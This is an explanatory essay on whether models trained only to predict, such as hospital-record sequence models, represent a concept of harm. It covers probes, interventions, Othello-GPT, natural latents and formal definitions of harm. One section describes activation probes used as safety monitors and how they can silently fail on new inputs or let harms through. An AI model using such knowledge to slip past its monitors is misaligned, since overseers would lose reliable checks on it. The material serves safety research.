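# Whether a Model Trained Only to Predict Has a Concept of Harm

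## What it would mean to find a harm concept in a predictor

A predictive model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a sequence, such as the next word of a text, the next frame of a video or the next entry in a patient's record. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude first train a neural network to predict text, then train it on instructions, preferences or rewards. The network produced by the first stage is called a base model. It is one kind of purely predictive model, a model whose only training signal is the probability it assigned to the data that came next.

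A model trained only to predict is not explicitly taught what harm is. Some safety proposals nevertheless assume that it has formed a concept of harm that researchers could find inside it, or that it will give sound answers to questions about harm. The reasoning is that texts and records describe many injuries, poisonings and deaths, so a model that predicts them well must have learned something about these events, and therefore represents harm. Each step needs support, and the last depends on what "represents" means.

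### The prediction loss

The training signal is a single number, the loss. For a sequence of N items it is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each item, given the items before it:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with the sum running from t = 1 to N.

Suppose that a hospital record continues with a blood test and then a diagnosis of internal bleeding, and that the model had given the test a probability of 0.50 and the bleeding 0.05. With natural logarithms:

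- blood test: −log 0.50 = 0.69
- internal bleeding: −log 0.05 = 3.00

The loss is the average of the two, 1.84. If the model had given the bleeding a probability of 0.10, the loss would have been 1.50. Training makes many small adjustments to the network that lower the loss in this way. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns, so a fatal bleed and a routine check-up with equal probability add the same amount to it. The formula has no term for whether an outcome is bad for the patient.

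Some models have been trained in this way on hospital records. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of them trained on the records of 118 million patients, drawn from a database run by the American software company Epic Systems. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger successor with 4.3 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 14,704 tokens. These tokens are symbols for diagnoses, drug orders, laboratory results, stretches of time and, new in this version, death. The developers aimed for a loss near 1.0. If the logarithms are natural, that corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.37 for the token that actually came next. Spreading the probability evenly over the whole vocabulary would give a loss of about 9.6.

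One can estimate risk with such a model by having it generate the rest of a patient's record many times and counting how often an event occurs. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) defines the target as the probability that a chosen event occurs before the end of some window, for example before discharge. For patients entering intensive care, *Autoregressive EHR Foundation Models with Multimodal Inputs* (2026) samples 20 continuations and takes the share that end in a death token as the risk of death. Nagarathnam and colleagues sampled 60 per patient and compared the results with recorded deaths. Their AUROC ranged from 0.821 to 0.942 across hospice, inpatient and outpatient settings. The AUROC is the chance that a patient who died received a higher risk estimate than a patient who did not, and guessing gives 0.5. So a model that was never taught about harm can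 forecast death fairly well.

Strictly, the model forecasts entries in a record. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the procedure that collects the training data to a camera pointed at the world. A user can give the model an observation to continue from, such as a chart with a drug order in it, but cannot give it the fact that the patient took the drug. Nagarathnam and colleagues point out that hospital records may miss deaths at home, and that their own data include drug orders but not when a nurse administers the drug.

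The loss also doesn't determine how the network makes its predictions. Hubinger and colleagues list candidates that range from a loose collection of rules of thumb to a full predictive model of the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws an analogy to evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, though a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. A training objective is evidence about the computation it produces, but one has to examine the computation as well.

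### Looking inside, and what to look for

Researchers looking for a concept in a network mostly work with activations, probes and interventions. An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from activations. In its simplest form, a linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, averages over the positions in the input, and classifies the property as present if the score passes a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) gives the equations. In an intervention, the researcher changes an activation, for instance by setting part of it to zero, lets the computation continue, and observes how the output changes.

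Philosophers have three more terms for what one might hope to find. A concept, such as HARM or DOSE, is a component of thought that sorts cases, and by itself it is neither true nor false. A proposition, such as "this dose will harm her", can be true or false. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, and people can take different attitudes to the same one. A doctor may believe that this dose will harm her, a pharmacist may only suppose it to work out which antidote to keep ready, and a poisoner may want it to be true. Some attitudes come in degrees. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, includes credence, the probability that someone gives to a proposition. He also argues that a list of the concepts active in a system gives too little information, because opposite propositions can contain the same concepts.

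### An overdose in a hospital record

A patient takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Her doctors monitor its effect with a test called the INR, which rises as her blood takes longer to clot. A physician then orders ten times her usual dose. A model trained only to continue hospital records receives her chart up to that point. Many of its continuations include a very high INR and then a diagnosis of bleeding, and some include death. People who say the model represents that the overdose harms the patient may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

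The weakest claim is that information about harm is present in the activations. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, come close to testing it on a small model of hospital records with 14.5 million parameters. They averaged its activations over the first 48 hours of each intensive-care stay and trained a linear probe to predict death in hospital. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.880 on one collection of records and 0.914 on another. A classifier that only counted the tokens in the same charts reached 0.827 and 0.864, so token counts already provided much of the information, and the network made somewhat more of it available. With the whole stay as input, the probe's scores rose to 0.967 and 0.975, but by then the chart could contain orders for comfort care, and a probe can predict death from those even if the model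 has no concept of what was happening to the patient. Death is also an imperfect measure of harm, because some patients die despite good treatment and an overdose can injure a patient who survives.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the information, so that its predictions would change without it. A probe cannot establish this, because researchers add the probe themselves and the model may compute its predictions in some other way. Testing the claim requires an intervention, and Sainsbury and colleagues tried one on warfarin itself. They used a second network to split activations into thousands of components and picked out those that respond to high INR results. They removed or weakened these components, had the model generate records for 200 patients, and measured how far the usual link between warfarin and a raised INR had shifted. In three of four versions of the experiment, the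 shift was larger than the average shift from removing equally many components at random, but in all four it fell within the range that the random removals produced. The test was weak and its result noisy, with only 10 to 20 random sets for comparison in each version, so it remains unclear whether the model uses these components. The experiment also concerned clotting results, while the probe concerned death, so even a clear success would not have shown that the model uses what the probe had found.

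A still stronger claim is that the model believes harm will occur. Suppose the other two claims are true, so that some state in the network tracks harm to the patient and makes a bleeding diagnosis more probable in the continuation. Now suppose a teacher enters the tenfold order into a copy of the chart, only to show students what the model will do. The input is the same, so the state and the continuations are too. The computation is equally consistent with a model that believes the patient is in danger and one that works out what would follow if she were. The samples do not settle the matter either. If 12 of 60 continuations end in death, the model may have a credence of 0.2 that she will die, or it may estimate that a fifth of charts like this one go on to contain a death entry, without having any view about her.

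### Three standards for "represented"

Part of the disagreement is about what "represents" means, and the definition affects which experiments count. On the information standard, an internal state represents harm if it carries information about harm, meaning that the two are statistically dependent and not by accident. On the causal-role standard, harm or signs of it must also cause the state, and the state must affect what the system does. On the best-explanation standard, a system represents that a dose will harm someone if the interpretation that makes the best sense of the whole system attributes that thought to it.

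*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, includes both information and causal role as standards for representation. It does not rank one above the other, and notes that different research projects need different notions. The information standard is very permissive, since it implies that a person's heart rate represents how excited she is. A middle position requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use, whether or not it ever does. A successful linear probe is the usual evidence for such a format. For language models, the philosopher Harding proposed in 2023 to require both information and use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes Harding's criteria and compares them with its own.

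The best-explanation standard comes from a different tradition, which Chalmers traces to the 1970s, when Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how an interpreter starting from nothing could work out what a person believes and wants. Davidson let the interpreter use only the person's behaviour, while Lewis allowed all the physical facts. In the warfarin case, the evidence is the pattern of the model's predictions over many drugs, doses and patients, rather than any single activation. If "it takes this dose to be harmful" explains that pattern better than "it has learned which codes tend to follow which", then attributing that judgement to the model is justified.

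A network can therefore meet some of the three standards and not others. The small model that Sainsbury and colleagues studied meets the information standard for death in hospital. It is an open question whether its warfarin components meet the causal-role standard, and the researchers did not design their experiments to address the best explanation of the model's overall behaviour.

### What hangs on the answer

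Developers already build safeguards that detect harm from a model's activations. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed probes that now run in Gemini, the company's chatbot. Gemini has had much training beyond prediction, but the method is the same for a base model, and it adds little computation because the network computes the activations anyway. Such a monitor can work even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects, as long as the link between activations and harm holds on new inputs. The evidence that it will hold is mixed, since probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones until the team changed the probes' design. A probe can fail in this way without warning if it has learned to detect something that merely accompanied harmful requests in its training examples.

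Guardrails that query the predictor itself about harm require more. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that withholds an output if the predicted probability of specified harms is too high. That probability is useful only if it is the probability of the harm itself rather than of a record of it. Suppose the patient on warfarin goes home with her tenfold prescription and dies there, and no one reports the death to the hospital. A model that gave a low probability to a death entry in her chart would have predicted the data correctly, but a guardrail that relied on that probability would have let the prescription through.

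## What training on prediction alone builds inside a model

The prediction loss does not specify how a network computes its probabilities. People who expect to find concepts inside it mostly rely on the compression argument, which is that a network has limited capacity and can save some of it by using one variable to summarise many observations. Researchers have tested this idea on board games and planetary orbits, where they know the hidden facts exactly and can check whether a network tracks them.

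### The compression argument

The hospital-record model that Nagarathnam and colleagues built has a vocabulary that allows about 3.2 trillion sequences of just three tokens, more than 700 for every parameter. Real charts are far longer, so the model can't store a separate prediction for every possible chart. It has to treat many charts alike, and its loss will be low if those charts tend to continue in similar ways.

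Hidden causes are often a good basis for such groupings. Suppose 30 kinds of chart entry, such as a high INR or a fall, are signs that a patient may be bleeding internally, and 30 others, such as a scan or a transfusion, tend to follow a bleed. A model that links each sign to each consequence separately needs 900 numbers. A model with an intermediate variable for how likely the patient is to be bleeding needs only 60, one for each sign and one for each consequence. This is a latent variable, which the model never observes but infers because it helps explain what the model does observe.

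The model makes this saving only when the signs predict the consequences through the bleed. If a hospital orders a scan after every fall, the model needs a separate link from falls to scans, and a variable for bleeding does not help. The argument also assumes that training finds the compact solution where one exists. The loss has no term for compactness, so the pressure towards it is indirect. It comes from the network's fixed size and the need to predict sequences it has never encountered.

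### Lookup tables and particle simulations

Good prediction doesn't logically require latent variables that track hidden causes. The standard counterexample is a lookup table with a row for every possible chart, where each row lists the correct probabilities for the next entry. The table would achieve the lowest possible loss, but it has no variable for bleeding, because two charts that share the same underlying bleed are just separate rows.

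The usual reply correctly rules out a complete table, which would need trillions of rows even if charts were only three tokens long, and nobody has the data to fill them. But a network could still store many partial rules, each linking a common short pattern to its usual continuation, and together these might cover most of the data. Counting parameters can't exclude this.

*Alignment By Default*, a 2020 essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, raises a different difficulty. A model of the world at the level of basic physics could predict people perfectly without singling out their values. It would track every hidden cause, but it would represent the warfarin patient as a very large number of particles and her blood loss as a change in where some of them are. No variable would stand for harm to her or for her wish to get better. Someone who already knew what to look for could perhaps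 calculate these things from the particles, but the model itself would not have done so.

No existing network comes close to simulating a patient's particles, so stored rules of thumb are the more practical worry today. Wentworth's case still matters for the compression argument, because it implies that limited capacity pushes a predictor towards human-level concepts, and that this pressure weakens as capacity grows.

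### A board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence for latent variables in a pure predictor comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. Each move was a token standing for one of the 60 squares that a player can fill. The model received no rules and no picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29% before training.

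An Othello game can open in only four ways. To check for memorisation, the team trained a new model on 20 million games that left out one of these openings, and with it a quarter of all possible games. On games it could not have memorised, the model predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. This is good evidence against a lookup table but weaker evidence against rules of thumb, since a rule learned from one opening may also work after another.

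Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes never had an error rate below 20%. Small nonlinear probes had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. So the activations contained the state of the board, at least in a form that a nonlinear probe could extract.

The researchers then tested whether Othello-GPT used its representation of the board. They picked a square, adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed, and let the computation continue. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both wrong and missing moves. Across 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the model's original predictions. On another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach,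 where memorised games would be little help, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. For predicting legal moves, the board representation therefore meets the causal-role standard as well as the information standard.

The linear probes had failed because of the categories they were trained on. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. The players alternate, so a disc that counts as "mine" at one move counts as "yours" at the next, and this coding suits a model that always has to predict the next player's move. Similarly, if a probe for harm fails, that may only mean that the model divides things up differently from the researcher.

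Knowing the right categories also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. They could also erase a disc, with 0.02 errors. But from about the middle of the game, the model often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one where probes could recover the whole board. The researchers suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Interventions on the board still worked in these positions, with 0.112 errors, so the model probably uses the board as well as shortcuts.

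The result holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello and report that all of them learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy.

However, Othello is an unusually favourable case for the compression argument. The list of moves determines the board exactly, and the board and whose turn it is determine which moves are legal. A hospital chart does not determine exactly how badly a patient is hurt, and how badly she is hurt only partly determines what the staff write next.

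### Distinctions that the next token does not reward

Even in Othello, a predictor doesn't need to track the whole board. Two different positions can allow exactly the same next moves, and a model that confused them would predict the next move just as well. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for this confusion by studying how a trained model learns new tasks. They gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the model further on a few examples. If the model organised games by their boards, it should give the same label to two games that reach the same board and tell apart games that reach different ones.

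Learning to predict Othello moves made a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, including Othello-GPT, worse at telling different boards apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.62, while a transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.84. The two scored about the same, 0.70 and 0.71, at treating games with the same board alike. Learning to predict moves also made the four other types of network tested worse at telling boards apart. All five were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. A model trained to draw the board often made errors, but its drawing still allowed exactly the right set of next moves.

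These findings are compatible with the interventions on Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues changed the board state represented in the network's activations and observed the effect on its next-move predictions, the task it was trained for. Vafa and colleagues tested what the network relies on when it learns a different task from a few examples. A model can represent the board in a form that it uses to predict moves but that doesn't carry over to a new task.

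The same reasoning applies to harm. Prediction training rewards a model for distinguishing two patients when their records are likely to continue differently. Suppose two patients receive the same wrong dose, and one suffers a week of pain that she never mentions. If nothing in either record depends on the pain, the loss does not reward the model for telling the two cases apart. A long record reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. The pain may show up months later in a missed appointment or a change of doctor, and tracking it would help the model predict those entries.

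### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test to see whether a network trained to predict planets' orbits would arrive at Isaac Newton's force of gravity. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses with gravity, a force that also applies to falling apples and tides.

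Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. On solar systems it had not encountered, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the data. The researchers then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, giving it the true force for 1% of the points. Its force predictions for the remaining points were poor.

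They then used more data to search for a formula describing the model's force predictions. Under Newton's law, the strength of the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, and did not include distance. The same search on a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities returned Newton's law every time. The researchers conclude that the orbit model behaves as if it had a collection of rules for particular tasks, and they cite earlier studies that found "bags of heuristics" in models trained on Othello and on arithmetic.

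A model can lack Newton's force and still have latent variables, because it could predict orbits using Kepler's ellipses. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *From Kepler to Newton*, starting with the published network, and found a problem in its input. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were close together in space. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. A network that represents space this poorly would struggle to compute the distances that gravity depends on.

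Liu and colleagues then trained new networks on a simpler version of the task, with a single planet and coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added some noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use:

| Past positions available | Probe for gravitational force (R²) | Probe for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
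| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network given two of a planet's past positions can work out where the planet is and how fast it is moving, then calculate how gravity bends its path. Given a hundred, it can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. The networks given more past positions, whose activations most closely matched Kepler's geometry, also made the more accurate long-range predictions. Newton's force appeared in the activations only when the input was restricted to fewer positions.

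The evidence comes only from linear probes, so the networks may not use what the probes found. It is still strong evidence that compression can produce a different latent variable from the one a researcher has in mind. A model trained on hospital records has a long history to work from, like the networks with a hundred positions. It might predict a bleeding diagnosis largely from the order in which a ward usually requests tests, and so track the ward's routine more closely than the patient's injury.

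### When two predictors must share a variable

These experiments each concern particular networks. A theorem by Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, gives general conditions under which one predictor's latent variable must be recoverable from another's. Call the predictors Alice and Bob, and suppose that each has a probability model of two observations, X₁ and X₂. In one of their examples, the observations are the detailed states of two well-separated regions of a gas at a steady temperature. Alice's latent variable is Λ_A and Bob's is Λ_B. The theorem has three conditions:

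- Agreement: Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations.
- Mediation: given the latent variable in either model, X₁ and X₂ are independent. The latent accounts for everything that one observation reveals about the other.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Alice's latent, and so is X₂ alone.

Temperature approximately satisfies the last two. One can measure it in either region, and once one knows it, the exact motion of the molecules in one region says nearly nothing about their motion in the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent. If Alice uses one, she is guaranteed that it is a function of Bob's latent, whichever latent Bob uses. The guarantee also survives small errors:

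H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The left side is the uncertainty about Alice's latent, in bits, that remains once Bob's is known. On the right, ε_med measures how far Bob's latent falls short of mediation, and ε_red is the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that can remain after seeing only one of the observations. If both are zero, Bob's latent fully determines Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely at the start. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so ε_med is zero. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, so seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. By the formula, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty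 about the first majority, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows nothing about the coin.

They also prove that Alice has no other way to get the guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, each observation must determine Alice's latent on its own.

The theorem guarantees less than a search for concepts needs. It says that one could calculate Alice's variable from Bob's, and this can be true even if nothing in Bob's model performs the calculation. The positions and velocities of all the molecules in a gas fix its temperature, but a simulation that stores only positions and velocities has no variable for temperature. Wentworth's particle-level model of a person is in the same situation. The theorem also concerns ideal probability models, and applying it to a trained network takes further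 argument. (Theorems that extract a world model from an agent's behaviour start elsewhere, from the agent's success at reaching goals.)

Wentworth and Lorell expect that real predictors with a bottleneck somewhere in the computation will often represent a natural latent, because it is the smallest variable that mediates between the observations. They present this as an intuition. It is a more exact version of the compression argument, with natural latents as the variables that limited capacity should favour.

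Harm may not be one of them. Suppose the two observations are the laboratory results and the nurses' notes for the patient on warfarin. Knowing how badly she is hurt does not make them independent, since both also reflect her age and her other illnesses. But the formula requires mediation only of Bob's latent, which could include all of these things. Redundancy is harder to satisfy, because either source alone may leave the harm uncertain. An internal bleed may affect the laboratory results for hours before a nurse notices anything, and pain may appear in the notes without any trace in the blood. In such cases ε_red is large and the bound is weak. A severe injury that shows up in every source is a better candidate than harm in general.

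### Electrons, effort and harm

Much of the disagreement about what a predictor will contain is about how closely concepts like harm resemble concepts like temperature. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, attributes his main difference with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, to this question. Wentworth expects most human concepts to translate into a powerful AI's internal concepts, and gives about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right that they will not. If they do not, he thinks instructions could not reliably keep their meaning inside such a system, and interpretability would find weak correlations at best.

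Yudkowsky replied in a comment on the post that he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, since electrons are part of the natural world it has to predict. He expects less overlap for concepts about possible actions, and much less for reflective concepts, such as "easy to understand", whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. People can judge ease by noticing how much effort something takes, but ease is not a feature of the environment, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead sort problems by which of several methods work on them. Yudkowsky counts human values among the heavily reflective concepts.

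Harm depends partly on physical facts, such as a ruptured blood vessel, and partly on the mind of the person affected. If a treatment prolongs a patient's life but leaves her in constant pain, whether it has harmed her depends on how she feels and what she wants. A person judging the case will often imagine being in her place, which a predictor with no experience of pain cannot do.

Another commenter in the thread replied that human values and human behaviour both depend on what goes on inside humans, so a system that has to predict people efficiently should end up with fairly explicit variables for what they value. The commenter compared this to predicting students' mistakes on a mathematics problem, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer. On this view, the patient's pain is reflective for her, but for the model it is an ordinary hidden cause, like the bleed.

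The reply is fairly strong for a model trained on text. Human writing is full of people complaining of harm, suing over it, apologising for it and arguing about whether it happened. A model that couldn't anticipate which events lead to these reactions would predict much of that writing badly. The compression argument therefore gives reason to expect a variable that sums up what the many descriptions of injury and grievance have in common, and the network doesn't need to feel effort or pain to form one. Hospital records are mostly codes and contain much less of this material.

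Training on text directly rewards predicting what people write about harm. For most injuries, this is much the same as tracking the harm itself, but the two differ when writers are mistaken or disagree. For centuries physicians described bloodletting as a cure, and a model trained only on their writings would have had to predict the praise. It might also have tracked the damage if the case notes recorded how the patients fared afterwards, just as knowing the right answer helps to predict a student's mistakes. But a variable for what physicians of the time regarded as harmful would have been useful on nearly every page, while a variable for the damage itself would have been useful only where the notes contained evidence of it.

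## What harm is, and why outcome statistics do not settle it

Case notes can record that a patient died after bloodletting, but not whether he would have lived without it. Most definitions of harm compare what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise. Outcome data contain only the first of these for each patient, so a model could predict outcomes as well as anyone can and still lack the information needed to identify which patients a treatment harmed.

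### Two accounts that usually agree

The most widely accepted definition of harm is the counterfactual comparative account. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes it as the view that an act harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off on balance if nobody had performed it. The tenfold dose of warfarin harms the patient if she bleeds and would not have bled without it.

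Causal accounts instead count an event as harmful if it causes a state that is bad for the person, such as pain, disease or death. The two accounts agree about the warfarin patient but disagree about cases of pre-emption, in which one cause brings about an outcome that another would otherwise have brought about. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later his body is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. The heart attack left him no worse off, so on the comparative account it did not harm him. But it caused his death, so on a causal account it did harm him, and most people would agree.

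Causal accounts have trouble with other cases. A thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings harms the winner, even though the winner is still rich and so not in a bad state. Richens and colleagues also object that these accounts rarely explain what it means for an act to cause a state, and that the standard formal explanations of causation use counterfactuals anyway.

### Harm as a formula

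Richens and colleagues turn the comparative account into a formula using a structural causal model. In such a model, an equation produces each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. To find out what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment, one uses what did happen to infer her noise terms, changes the treatment, and solves the equations again with the same noise. For outcomes that take separate values, the harm of an act is:

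h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}, with the sum running over y*.

- a is the act, here the tenfold dose, and ā is a default act to compare it with, such as the usual dose.
- x is the context, meaning facts that the act cannot influence, such as the patient's age.
- y is the actual outcome, Y_ā is the outcome the default act would have produced, and y* is a possible value of it.
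- M is the structural causal model.
- U is the utility, a number for how good an act and its outcome are for the patient.

For each outcome that the default act might have produced, the formula takes how much better it would have been for her and multiplies that difference by the outcome's probability given what actually happened. The "max" excludes cases in which she would have been worse off, which count towards a matching formula for benefit. Averaging h over an act's possible outcomes gives its expected harm before anyone performs it. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the act's gain in expected utility over the default.

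The default act also separates harming someone from failing to benefit him. Suppose Batman keeps golf clubs that he might have given to Robin. Robin would have been better off with the gift, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. The formula gives zero harm if the default is that Batman keeps the clubs. If Robin had paid for them in advance, the natural default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would be harmful.

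### Adding actual causation

The basic formula still gives zero harm for Batman's heart attack. Beckers and colleagues deal with such cases by building on a definition of actual causation. They write X for the variable that may have done the harm, x for its actual value and x′ for an alternative. O is the outcome, with actual value o, u is utility, and d is a default utility, roughly the level of well-being that one could expect for the person. X = x harms her if, for some x′ and some outcome o′:

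- H1: u(o) < d. The actual outcome is worse than the default.
- H2: X = x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

The causal claim in H2 has three conditions. First, X = x and O = o must both have occurred. Second, changing X to x′ while holding some set of other variables, W, at their actual values must give o′. Third, the cause must have no superfluous parts. If W is empty, the second condition is the ordinary test of whether o′ would have occurred had X been x′.

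In Batman's case, W contains one variable, whether the cannonball kills him. The cannonball did not kill him, because he was already dead. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. If the default utility is that of being alive, the heart attack also harmed him.

Strict harm must also meet a further condition, H3, which requires that changing X to x′, with nothing held fixed, would not have led to a worse outcome. Suppose a self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures its passenger, when otherwise it would have hit a stationary car and injured him more severely. If those were its only options, the car harmed him but did not strictly harm him.

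Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption by counting only some of the causal paths from an act to its outcome. When a thief robs a man moments before another thief would have, they leave out the path by which the first robbery prevents the second. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom, with no principle for choosing the paths. They also describe a doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient who turns out to have a severe allergy. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor's act is the same as the default and the formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues answer that someone asking whether the drug harmed her should compare it with no drug.

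Definitions of harm that hold some facts fixed also face a counterexample. A soldier is drowning, and his officer does not try to rescue him. A sharpshooter kills the soldier because nobody attempts a rescue. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. If we hold fixed that the second sharpshooter did not fire, we can derive that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

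Both definitions therefore need judgements that go beyond the causal facts. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip. This harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters can expect tips, but not a waiter in a country where they can't, even though the causal structure is the same. A predictor that applied the concept of harm as people do would have to track these expectations as well as causes and effects.

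### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

The main example in *Counterfactual harm* is a disease from which half of untreated patients recover. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so its recovery rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. Treatment 2 has the same recovery rate, but it cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction.

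Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after receiving it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered on their own. The model in the paper assumes that the allergy is independent of whether a patient can fight off the disease, so half of the 20% who die would have lived, which gives an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. With recovery worth 1 and death 0, the full comparison is:

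| | Recovery rate | Would have died untreated, but recover (benefit) | Would have recovered untreated, but die (harm) | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% | 30% |

The 10% figure depends on the independence assumption. Treatment 2 would harm nobody if only patients who would have died anyway had the allergy, whereas it would harm 20% of patients if only those who would have recovered anyway had it. The recovery rates would be the same in both cases. Those rates are also consistent with treatment 1 harming anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients. Concluding that it harms nobody requires the further premise that it has no effect on the patients it fails to cure.

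The result depends on the definition too. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues measure harm as how far the actual utility falls below the default utility or the utility of an alternative outcome, whichever is lower, using the alternative that makes this gap largest. Suppose the default is survival and the alternatives are no treatment and the other drug. Of the 20% who die on treatment 1, four in five would have survived on treatment 2 because they are not allergic to it. Of the 20% who die on treatment 2, four in five would have survived on treatment 1. A simple average over patients then gives 16% harm for both drugs. Richens and colleagues consider it a flaw that treatment 1 counts as harmful at all, since people normally measure a medicine's harms against not taking it.

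### Two models that no trial can separate

An even simpler case shows how little outcome rates can reveal. Let T be 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones, and let Y be 1 for recovery and 0 for death. E is a noise term that is 1 for half of the patients and 0 for the rest. Here are two structural causal models:

- Model 1: Y = E.
- Model 2: Y = E if T = 0, and Y = 1 − E if T = 1.

| Patients | Model 1, untreated | Model 1, treated | Model 2, untreated | Model 2, treated |
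|---|---|---|---|---|
| E = 1 (half) | recover | recover | recover | die |
| E = 0 (half) | die | die | die | recover |

In both models, half of the patients recover without treatment and half recover with it, so a randomised trial of any size would give the same results for both. But in model 1 the treatment makes no difference to anyone, while in model 2 it kills half of the patients and saves the other half. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the same example with two versions of a website, where half of users click on a link in each version. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have caused half of the users to click and stopped the other half from clicking.

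Kallus proves that data on people's features, treatments and outcomes determine the share harmed only if, for almost every kind of person that the features distinguish, the outcome is certain under at least one of the options being compared. This is rarely the case. If a blood test revealed E, a trial could report results separately for the two groups, and the two models would imply quite different results. Better records can therefore reduce the uncertainty about the share harmed, and a predictor that uses more of a patient's history has more information.

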